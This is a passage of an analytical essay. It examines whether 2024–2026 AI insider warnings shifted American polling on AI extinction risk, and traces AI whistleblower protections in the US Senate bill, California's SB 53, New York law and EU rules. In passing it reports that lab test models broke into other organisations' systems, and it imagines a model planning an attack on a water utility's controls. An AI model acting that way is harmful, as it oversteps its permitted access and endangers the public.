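Before Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, many Americans already thought that AI might end humanity, but very few counted it among the issues that mattered most to them. This makes it hard to say whether an insider warning has alarmed the public, because people can believe in a danger without thinking about it much, and can favour a law against it without doing anything to get one. Pollsters ask separately about belief in the danger, how much it is on people's minds and support for action, and the answers have not risen and fallen together.

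### The same question, asked again

Pollsters can detect a change in opinion only by asking similar people the same question more than once. YouGov has asked about extinction most often. It asks Americans from an online panel of volunteers how concerned they are, if at all, that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) put this question to 20,810 adults about a month before Geoffrey Hinton announced his departure from Google. YouGov (2023) repeated it that November, MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported the late 2024 round, and YouGov (2025) asked again the following summer.

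| Interviews | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Concern was seven points lower six months after the Right to Warn letter than six months before it, and with samples of this size, that gap is probably real. The letter may have frightened people for a few weeks in June 2024, but any such effect had gone by December. Concern was still only 37% in March 2025. It then rose to 43% by the end of June, though none of the best-known resignations or letters came that spring. This six-point rise is close to what chance can produce, because YouGov gives the June poll a margin of error of about four points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of nearly six.

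Pew Research Center (2026) has asked a broader question over more of the period, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. Hinton left Google in those months, and the lab chiefs signed their one-sentence statement on extinction, so warnings may have contributed. But ChatGPT had just come out, and many people were encountering this kind of AI for the first time. The share has hardly moved since then. It was 51% in August 2024, ten weeks after the Right to Warn letter, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

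A YouGov (2026) survey of 2,177 adults about technology in general happened to begin nine days after Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig resigned, and ran from 18 February to 1 March. It found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That wording could cover nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI, so it ought to attract at least as much concern as a question about AI alone. Yet the figure was slightly lower than the 43% who had worried about AI the previous June. Among people who had worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, about the same as everyone else.

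YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov had published these figures by 15 September 2026, a week after Coxon resigned, but it is unclear whether the 2026 interviews came before or after his post. Even if they came after, a comparison across three years cannot isolate the effect of one week. Part of the gap had probably opened earlier, since 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans in the February survey were concerned that a technology would end humanity.

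Opinion more likely shifted because AI became a partisan subject as a Republican president promoted it, though the data can't confirm that. If insiders had simply persuaded whoever heard them, conservatives should have become more worried too.

YouGov also measures alarm more directly by asking people to choose words for how they feel about AI. In YouGov (2024), 22% of Americans chose "scared", as did 23% in YouGov (2026), which surveyed 1,099 adults between 31 March and 2 April 2026. In both years 54% chose "cautious". Americans' opinion of AI worsened over much the same period, although they did not become noticeably more frightened of it. The share expecting it to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in April 2026.

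### Before and after Coxon

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans both before and after Coxon's post whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 March, 55% expected more harm than good, up from 44% in April 2025. A second survey with the same title, published on 30 September (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), put the figure at 53%. Public opinion of AI had worsened before the summer and did not worsen further after September's warnings.

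This is good evidence of how people felt about AI in daily life but weaker on whether they feared extinction, since someone could have become terrified of superintelligence in September and still found AI useful for planning meals.

YouGov's other results suggest that worry about AI did increase in September, perhaps modestly, but the size of the increase is uncertain, and so is whether it lasted. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports that, in interviews from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of what YouGov called warnings about the technology.

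### Why 53%, 63% and 73% are not a trend

The polls that made headlines measured different things, and together they made public fear appear to climb much more steeply. In October 2025, 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. In mid-September 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that it would, and two weeks later 73% were concerned about human survival.

The first figure comes from YouGov's (2025) survey for Yahoo, reported in the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The second comes from a poll by the London pollster Public First for Politico, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The third comes from Quinnipiac. A fourth poll, from the magazine The Argument, gets much less attention in this context. The magazine's director of political data, Jain (2026), describes it in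 *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

| Pollster | Interviews | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo | 23 to 27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
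| Public First for Politico | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% moderate or greater |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned people are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The pollsters asked about different things, so the four results can't be read as a trend. A trend would mean that belief in the danger halved between October and June and then more than doubled by mid-September, which is very unlikely.

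A woman who has thought for years that AI has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out humanity could appear sceptical in one poll and worried in two others without changing her mind. If YouGov asks her whether this outcome is likely, she says no. If Public First asks how great the risk is, she may well call it moderate or even significant, since a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is not small. If Quinnipiac asks whether she is concerned, she says she is very concerned, just as people insure a house that they don't expect to burn down.

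The answer options also affect poll results. Public First's 63% includes 26% who chose "moderate", and people who haven't thought much about a subject often pick a middle option. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that only 37% called the risk significant or almost certain, while 22% thought it very small or nonexistent. The title's "terrified" is too strong a word for people who see a moderate risk.

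People also tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them, especially when each statement comes separately. In the Yahoo survey, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. But Android Central (2025) reported that 61% of the same respondents thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 24% must have thought both were likely. The two beliefs are compatible, since a system could escape human control without being more intelligent than people, but it is doubtful that so many respondents had reasoned this way. In an April 2023 YouGov survey, 44% said that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 25% said the same of an alien invasion.

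### Why one resignation cannot take the credit

SmarterArticles wrote that the September week "did move the numbers", but it cited only the 63%, with no earlier answer to the same question for comparison. Even if Public First had asked in August and found a lower figure, it would be hard to tell how much of the change was due to Coxon. By the time Public First began its interviews on 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive had published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had backed him. President Trump had told reporters that he had no concerns about extinction. Coxon's resignation probably helped cause some of this, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's test models had also broken into other organisations' systems that summer.

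Worry about AI's effect on jobs was growing independently. Before Coxon resigned, Gallup (2026) reported that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%. Pew found that the share who expected fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. People who fear for their jobs may give gloomier answers to every question about AI, including questions about extinction.

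Interviewing the same people before and after a warning would help show whether it alarmed them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, of whom 1,241 had also taken part in February and March. If it interviewed them again after September, it could see who had changed their answers and ask what they had heard. This wouldn't prove that Coxon changed their minds, since people who follow AI news hear other news too. But it would rule out the possibility that the results differed only because two polls had reached different kinds of people.

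Ordinary polls can also miss quite large effects. If a warning made one in twenty American adults (about 13 million people) newly concerned, two polls of 1,100 people each would probably not detect the change.

### What people wanted done

Support for regulation was high long before the September warnings. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 75% of Americans wanted AI to be more regulated, including 48% who wanted it much more regulated, while 4% wanted less regulation. After the warnings, Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% held that view. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but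 not stop it.

Two of the autumn polls seem to conflict because only one of them separated slowing from stopping. Public First asked people to choose between pausing, because AI is already "good enough", and carrying on for the sake of the benefits, and 48% chose to pause while 31% chose to carry on. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. People who want a slowdown had no obvious answer to Public First's question, and some of them probably chose to carry on. Far fewer people therefore want a full halt than want development at least slowed.

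Americans were also much less sure about particular laws than about regulation in general. When YouGov asked in the spring whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, 31% were in favour, 40% were against and 30% did not know. A legislator who saw only the 75% figure might expect more pressure from voters than they would apply.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

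Insiders hope that their position will make people listen, and there is some reason in the polls to think it might. About half of Public First's respondents believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet in Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people evidently think the executives are sincere about the danger but still don't trust them to deal with it. People may put more trust in a researcher who has just resigned and has no product to promote, but none of these polls tested that.

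In May, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) showed respondents warnings from well-known figures and asked for their reactions. Elon Musk's statement that AI is an existential danger made an impression on many, but a majority did not trust him to manage that danger. Every respondent to that question saw Musk's name, so the result cannot show how they would have reacted to the same words from someone else.

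To test whether the messenger matters, a survey has to vary the name at random. YouGov did this in the same October 2025 survey that asked about AI and humanity, but with a question about the demolition of the White House's East Wing. It showed a random half of respondents a statement by President Trump in favour of the demolition. Approval was 26% in both halves, and disapproval was 59% among those who read the statement and 57% among the rest. A famous name may add nothing when people have already taken sides. Extinction from AI is a newer subject on which fewer people have fixed views, so the messenger could matter more. A survey could measure the effect by randomly attributing the same warning to a named chief executive, a named departing researcher or nobody.

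### How quickly attention fell

Daily views of Coxon's post fell by more than 90% in less than a week. Axios reported that the post gained more than 110 million views in its first day or so. It then gained about 40 million on the second day and around 6 million a day over the next three.

The subject stayed in the news after the resignation post. Politico published its poll on 16 September, CBS on the 18th, Quinnipiac on the 30th and the Associated Press on 8 October. News organisations rarely pay for polls on subjects they think their audience has forgotten, so editors probably still expected interest a month after the resignation. Daily counts of searches and news stories would be better evidence. They would show that September had a lasting effect only if they were still above their August level at the end of the year. Comparing them with the previous winter would overstate the effect,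 because AI was already gaining attention. Blue Rose Research (2026), which surveyed 8,559 people between 22 and 25 January, ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in importance but found that it had risen more than any other over the previous year.

For the earlier warnings, the polls put only an upper limit on how long any alarm lasted. If the Right to Warn letter made Americans more concerned about AI in general, the increase had gone by August 2024, when Pew polled them. British opinion was just as stable a year earlier. When the UK held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and the front pages again carried predictions of catastrophe, only 18% of Britons told YouGov that risks to human survival were the first thing AI brought to mind. Half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*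 reports that the figures had hardly changed since its previous poll.

### Is the public complacent?

The Argument's poll of 3,008 voters offers the clearest evidence that people can believe AI is dangerous without considering it a top issue. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Exactly 25% of all respondents held that belief and did not name AI.

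In June 2026, voters who expected AI to end the human race were hardly any more likely than other voters to treat it as a priority. Out of every 100 voters, 27 expected extinction, and about two of those 27 ranked AI in their top two priorities, as did about four of the other 73. That works out to roughly 7% of those who expected extinction and 5% of everyone else. Rounding could move either percentage by a point or two, so there may be no difference at all.

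SmarterArticles concludes from evidence of this kind that people who accept the warnings do nothing about them. Some of its examples are weak. It notes that AI was not among the 16 worries in a March 2026 Gallup survey, but Gallup had left AI off the list, so respondents could not have chosen it. It also points out that the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety drew only around 300 people. That march took place in London in February, more than six months before the warning in question, so its turnout cannot show how people responded to that warning.

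The share of Americans who had tried a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in July 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), whose latest round covered 5,154 adults. The resignations and open letters of those years did not stop more people from trying the products. Frequent users don't seem to dismiss the danger, either. In YouGov's survey of April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

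However, using a chatbot is weak evidence that someone doubts the warnings. A smoker who believes that cigarettes kill can protect himself by quitting, but a person who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone gains no protection by giving up chatbots, because the labs will train the next model whether or not she subscribes. A mass boycott might slow the labs down, but she has no reason to expect one. The same reasoning applies less strongly to voting, because voters can sometimes choose between candidates who disagree about AI.

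The low ranking of AI is harder to explain, since it takes no effort to tell a pollster that an issue matters. But voters could pick only two issues from The Argument's list, and food prices or a parent's illness affect them this week. Their belief about AI and extinction may also be weak. Someone who had never considered the subject until an interviewer raised it can say "likely" without forming a conviction that would guide their behaviour.

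People who act on their worries about AI mostly act on worries other than those in the warnings. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans at the end of 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that the most common fears were job loss (64%) and dependence on AI for thinking (56%). Even when asked about harm to humanity, Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about people using AI against others (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%), the danger Coxon had in mind. According to Common Dreams (2026), the construction of data centres near people's homes became the dominant AI issue of the 2026 election season.

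Jain thinks a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then change very fast. Voters in his poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already in use. He compares AI with abortion. Polls had long indicated that overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they gave little idea of how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to shift opinion on AI in the same way.

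## Did the warnings lead to whistleblower protections?

The 2024 warnings barely changed poll results, but they reached a US senator's office within weeks. By December 2026, they had contributed to a narrow California law and a much broader federal bill that Congress had not passed. The broadest protections already in force, in New York and the European Union, did not result from the warnings, because legislators had agreed on those protections before AI insiders spoke up.

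Documents link the warnings to these laws at some steps, but at others the only evidence of a link is the timing or the people involved.

### From a complaint to a Senate bill

On 1 July 2024, 27 days after the Right to Warn letter, lawyers for OpenAI insiders wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They wanted the agency to enforce its rules against secrecy agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, the lawyers represented "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers and referred to a formal complaint filed shortly before.

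The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group whose co-founder Stephen Kohn put the case to Gensler, says the rule is 21F-17(a). It forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break it without suing anybody, since the wording of a contract may be enough to keep people quiet.

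It is only an inference that the Right to Warn letter led to the complaint. Both objected to secrecy agreements, but the complainants were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them had signed the letter. Their lawyers may also have started working on the complaint before the letter was published.

Whistleblowers gave Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, a copy of the letter to Gensler, and his office shared it with the Associated Press. Grassley said that OpenAI's agreements "must change". On 1 August he wrote to Sam Altman, citing the SEC complaint, the Right to Warn letter, and a Washington Post report in which employees said OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety procedures to launch GPT-4o on time (Grassley, 2024).

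Grassley gave OpenAI two weeks to say whether it had removed the restrictive terms, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities. Staff do not need their employer's permission to contact the SEC, so any number above zero for the last question would have suggested that some employees thought they did.

Grassley was also easy to convince. By his own account, he had objected to restrictive secrecy agreements for more than a decade, including at federal agencies, so the insiders only had to persuade him that the AI industry used them too.

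On 17 September 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned four former insiders: William Saunders from OpenAI, Margaret Mitchell from Google, David Evan Harris from Meta, and Helen Toner, who had sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman. Saunders testified that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. The bill that followed protects reports of such lapses, and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, co-sponsored it, so the hearing probably influenced the bill. However, Leopold Aschenbrenner had already complained publicly about OpenAI's security, and the drafters could have had him in mind.

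Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. His announcement, which the website Capitol Releases reproduces, mentions his 2024 letter to OpenAI as background. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites the labs' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. It also reports that 22 groups had written in support. Their letter, which Capitol Releases excerpts, cited the employees' warnings of June 2024.

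These documents show that OpenAI's exit agreements and the protest against them helped bring about the bill, as Bullock and Arnold also concluded. They don't show that Grassley's co-sponsors shared the insiders' fear of losing control of AI. Chris Coons, the leading Democrat, gave the more general reason that he had long worried about how much more technology companies know about the harms of their products than regulators and the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). A senator can support the bill for this reason without having any view on extinction.

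### What the federal bill would do

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays them for work, so a hospital that uses AI to sort patients would have the same duty not to retaliate as a frontier lab.

A worker could report any of the following:

- a security lapse that might let someone steal AI at or beyond the state of the art
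- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The provision on dangers would apply even when the employer has broken no law, which would fill the gap that the Right to Warn signers had complained about. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the statute that protects federal civil servants. Courts applying it consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. They have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

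A tester who has watched a model plan an attack on a water company's control system could probably meet this standard, because she can describe what the model did, who might misuse it and when the company plans to release it. Evan Hubinger warned of a far greater harm, that AI could kill everyone, but he would struggle to show that this danger is specific. Bullock and Arnold expect the bill would not protect reports of "highly speculative future harms".

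The phrase about failing "to appropriately respond" is new to federal whistleblower law, and the bill's supporters dislike it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that the company could cite any response, however cosmetic, in its defence. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill also protects an employee who reasonably but wrongly believes that the company failed to respond. But nobody knows yet what counts as an appropriate response, so an employee's lawyer could not tell her beforehand whether her belief was reasonable.

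The wording also creates a timing problem. If the tester tells her manager about the danger the day she discovers it, the company has not yet failed to respond. Her first report may therefore be unprotected, even though it is the report a careful company would most want. A court might well read the bill as protecting her, but Congress could remove the doubt by deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend.

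The bill would protect reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports inside the company to a supervisor or to someone the worker reasonably believes has the power to investigate or act. It would not protect statements to journalists, campaign groups or the public.

An employer could not dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or harass a worker for a lawful report, or discriminate against one in the terms of "post-employment". A company that punished a former employee by cancelling vested equity would probably break this rule. If a company did retaliate, the worker would proceed as follows:

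1. The worker files a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The bill borrows the procedure from aviation, one of several industries for which Congress has written whistleblower laws, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains.
2. The worker shows that the report was a contributing factor in the retaliation, meaning that it played some part. The company can then win only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.
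3. If the department has not issued a final decision after 180 days, the worker can sue in a federal court and ask for a jury.

Under the bill, a worker can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department, and the aviation procedure allows just 90 days for that complaint. Gitau and colleagues count the longer period for going to court among the bill's strengths, since it runs for six years after the retaliation and in some cases up to ten. But unless Congress changes these rules, someone who spends four months looking for a lawyer could lose the right to sue.

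A worker who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. A researcher earning $400,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million in back pay, before interest. If she had also lost unvested shares worth $3 million, she would have to persuade the court to count them, because the bill does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested equity as unsettled, a serious weakness in an industry that pays so much of its compensation in shares.

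Workers could not sign away any of these rights, and an employer could not force them into arbitration before they sought relief. OpenAI's exit papers had required most disputes to go to a private arbitrator, so being able to take one to a federal jury would be a considerable change.

However, the bill would only partly ban the agreements that inspired it. It invalidates waivers of the rights it creates, but those rights don't include criticising a company in public. If it had been law in early 2024, it would have barred OpenAI from punishing Daniel Kokotajlo for reporting a danger to a senator, but not from making his vested equity depend on a promise never to disparage the company in the press.

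The bill also would not have protected most of the well-known warnings, since Jan Leike, Mrinank Sharma, Jacob Coxon and the signers of the Right to Warn letter all addressed the public. It would probably mainly encourage reports that the public doesn't hear about, at least at first.

### Eighteen months without a vote

The Senate sent the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which Bill Cassidy chairs. Grassley chairs a different committee, Judiciary, so he could not schedule a vote on his own bill. PolicySoup, which tracks congressional business, still listed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act at the committee stage in the summer of 2026.

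Opposition does not seem to explain the delay. In June 2025 Bullock and Arnold knew of no substantial resistance from industry and thought the bill as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who introduced the House version with the Democrat Ted Lieu, had also led an effort to stop states from regulating AI. Investors and commentators who usually dislike AI regulation had welcomed similar protections in California. Bullock and Arnold attribute this broad support to the bill's light burden on companies, which can comply simply by not retaliating. Even a widely supported bill can stall, though, if congressional leaders have more urgent things to do.

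Supporters therefore turned to a bill that Congress could not easily ignore, the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets annual defence policy. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to it. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They said the amendment added contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered independent contractors.

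The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists the amendment as number 6115. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which means that it was neither approved nor rejected but stayed on file for a senator to call up later. Senators filed more than 230 amendments to the defence bill that day alone, and most of them will probably not become law. Neither OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach nor Coxon's resignation in September can have prompted the amendment, because both came later.

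*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate text under discussion was still the Armed Services Committee's version. Grassley and Coons had proposed adding the whistleblower protections to that committee's bill, so it presumably did not contain them. In that case, the protections could become law through the defence bill only if the Senate voted to add them or negotiators from the two chambers put them into the final text.

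In early December, the House Armed Services Committee's official page for the bill, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, had the House texts but no compromise text. Citing Bloomberg, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* on 4 December that the package could appear that week. Congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills on chip exports, so late additions were possible. As of 5 December 2026, it was still unknown whether the final bill would include the whistleblower amendment. The amendment had not become law, but no official document showed that negotiators had dropped it.

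The House process produced a different proposal that is easy to confuse with this one. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a plan for the Defense Department to record and investigate incidents involving its own AI, with some provision for protected disclosures. The plan could help people who find faults in military systems, but it would do little for a researcher at a commercial lab.

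Whistleblower protections also appear in the Great American AI Act, a wide-ranging bipartisan draft that was circulating by August 2026. Sayidali and colleagues welcomed these protections with reservations but still considered Grassley's bill the strongest proposal. When whistleblower protections are part of a large AI law, a dispute over any other part can block them, as had already happened in California.

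### California's second attempt

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very large models to guard against catastrophic harm and protected employees who reported dangers to the state's attorney general. The dispute over the OpenAI agreements strengthened the case for the whistleblower section, but it could not have caused the bill, because the agreements became public after Wiener introduced it.

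Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), who had both signed the Right to Warn letter, told Governor Gavin Newsom and legislative leaders in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely. They listed the exit agreements, the early release of GPT-4 in India and a security breach as reasons not to rely on voluntary disclosure. They found it revealing that Altman had called for regulation while his company lobbied against SB 1047. OpenAI preferred federal rules, but they replied that Congress had made clear it would not pass meaningful ones.

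The Right to Warn letter had called for the freedom to go public as a last resort, but Saunders and Kokotajlo now praised SB 1047 for protecting intellectual property by "only protecting disclosures to government officials". They may have changed their minds or decided that a narrower right was worth having.

More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies also urged Newsom to sign the bill. He vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost and took too little account of how people used them. The veto also blocked the bill's whistleblower section, which was not his main objection.

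Early in 2025 Wiener tried again with SB 53, which at first consisted mostly of whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing resources. He later added safety and transparency duties, and Newsom signed the bill that September. The whistleblower sections took effect on 1 January 2026. Wiener wrote both bills and carried the idea of whistleblower protections over from SB 1047. It is less clear how much the insiders' letters contributed. They had failed to prevent the veto, but they probably helped make whistleblower protection the least controversial part of the package.

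SB 53 protects fewer people than the federal bill would. It applies to companies that train the largest models, and it covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover contractors. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not have qualified.

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which means, among other conditions, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The employee may also report that the company has broken SB 53 itself. This second option could be more useful, because the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a lab had promised to withhold models with certain dangerous abilities and then released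 one, an employee could report the violation without having to estimate how many people it might kill.

Reports may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Companies may not use a contract to prevent these reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on what they have done about it, and brief their directors every quarter. The channel meets part of the Right to Warn letter's demand for anonymous reporting, but it need not reach regulators or outside experts.

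### Older laws in New York and Europe

New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, has no comparable whistleblower sections. Employees there rely on the state's general labour law, which since 2022 has protected reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the employer has broken no law. The labour law covers former employees and many contractors in every industry. An employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent and serious danger. The RAISE Act still helps indirectly, because employees can report violations of any duty it imposes on a lab.

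A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. The AI Act extended that protection to people who report breaches of its own rules, from 2 August 2026. Negotiators had agreed on the Act in December 2023, six months before the Right to Warn letter, so the OpenAI dispute did not influence it.

The directive covers employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders and people who help someone make a report. It lets them go straight to the authorities. It also protects those who go public if they have reported a breach and nobody has acted in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. The Right to Warn signers had asked for a similar option to go public as a last resort.

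The EU Whistleblower Directive applies only to breaches of law, but these can include technically lawful conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, and breaches that are very likely but have not yet happened. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including serious risks to public health and safety. A company that creates a danger without breaking California law may therefore still breach EU law if it plans to sell the model in Europe.

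The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of publicly traded companies when they report securities or shareholder fraud, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public in the autumn of 2026. A researcher who believes Anthropic has misled investors about a model can now use it, but one who thinks the company is running a dangerous model after accurately describing the danger cannot.

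### One worried employee under three sets of rules

The differences are easier to see in the earlier case of the safety tester. The tester's managers are about to release a model that can help users plan cyberattacks. The likely damage is tens of millions of dollars, and no American law forbids the launch.

| | Federal bill | California's SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | No | Since January 2026 | For the AI Act, since August 2026 |
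| Does it cover her? | Yes | Yes, because she assesses serious risks | Yes, if an EU country's law governs her work |
| Can she report this danger? | Probably, if she reasonably thinks the response inadequate | Probably not, because the likely damage is too small | Only if she can connect it to a breach of EU law |
| Whom may she tell? | Managers, agencies, the Attorney General, Congress | Managers, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Her employer or the authorities |
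| May she go to the press? | No | No | Yes, as a last resort or in an emergency |
| What if the company fires her? | Her job back, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Court orders and legal fees, besides other state remedies | National remedies; the employer must justify the dismissal |
| Can a contract remove her rights? | No | No | No |

If the tester works in San Francisco, SB 53 is the only one of these laws that clearly applies to her today. She would be more likely to be protected if the model could bring down a regional power grid, because the damage might then exceed the law's $1 billion threshold. But the threshold gives testers an incentive to estimate high, since one who expects $50 million in damage has less protection than a more easily alarmed one who has reasonable grounds to fear $1 billion. The federal standard avoids this by covering substantial dangers without setting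 a dollar figure.

None of the three would much help an employee who shares Coxon's concern that competition will lead all the labs to build something they cannot control. That concern involves several companies, depends on models that do not exist yet and includes no allegation of a particular failure. The EU rules might help if the employee could tie the concern to a lab's inadequate risk assessment.

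### What supporters want to add

Gitau and colleagues support the federal bill, but they worry most about outside evaluators, who are among the people best placed to notice a danger. Labs often let outside organisations test a model before release, sometimes without paying them. An evaluator at such an organisation might see that a lab had reported only the favourable results. The bill would stop her employer from punishing her for telling a regulator. But because the lab does not employ her, the bill would not stop it from ending the partnership or pressing her organisation to remove her.

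A similar gap weakened the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Labor Department read it narrowly and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. After protests from Grassley and another senator, who had written the provision, Congress extended it to subsidiaries in 2010. Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to cover anyone with access to a lab's non-public system under a written agreement with the lab.

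They also want it to protect reports that a lab has broken a state's AI law. Without this, a researcher who told Congress that her employer had violated SB 53 might have no federal protection unless she could also point to a serious danger. Workers on visas can also lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs. The bill does not address this risk, and double back pay two years later is a poor remedy for it.

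The penalties may be too small to matter to the companies. The $1.2 million in the earlier example is trivial for a lab with billions in revenue. Gitau and colleagues propose criminal penalties for managers who deliberately retaliate, and fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, which would be up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in annual revenue.

The bill also offers no reward for reporting. Bullock and Arnold note that the SEC's programme has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of nearly $5 million each, although a few very large awards may raise that average. Under the bill, an AI researcher who stands to lose millions in equity would get at most compensation, and only after winning a case. Rewards might bring in more reports, but they would make a whistleblower's sincerity harder to judge, since reporting would no longer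 be clearly against their self-interest.

### How broad should protection be?

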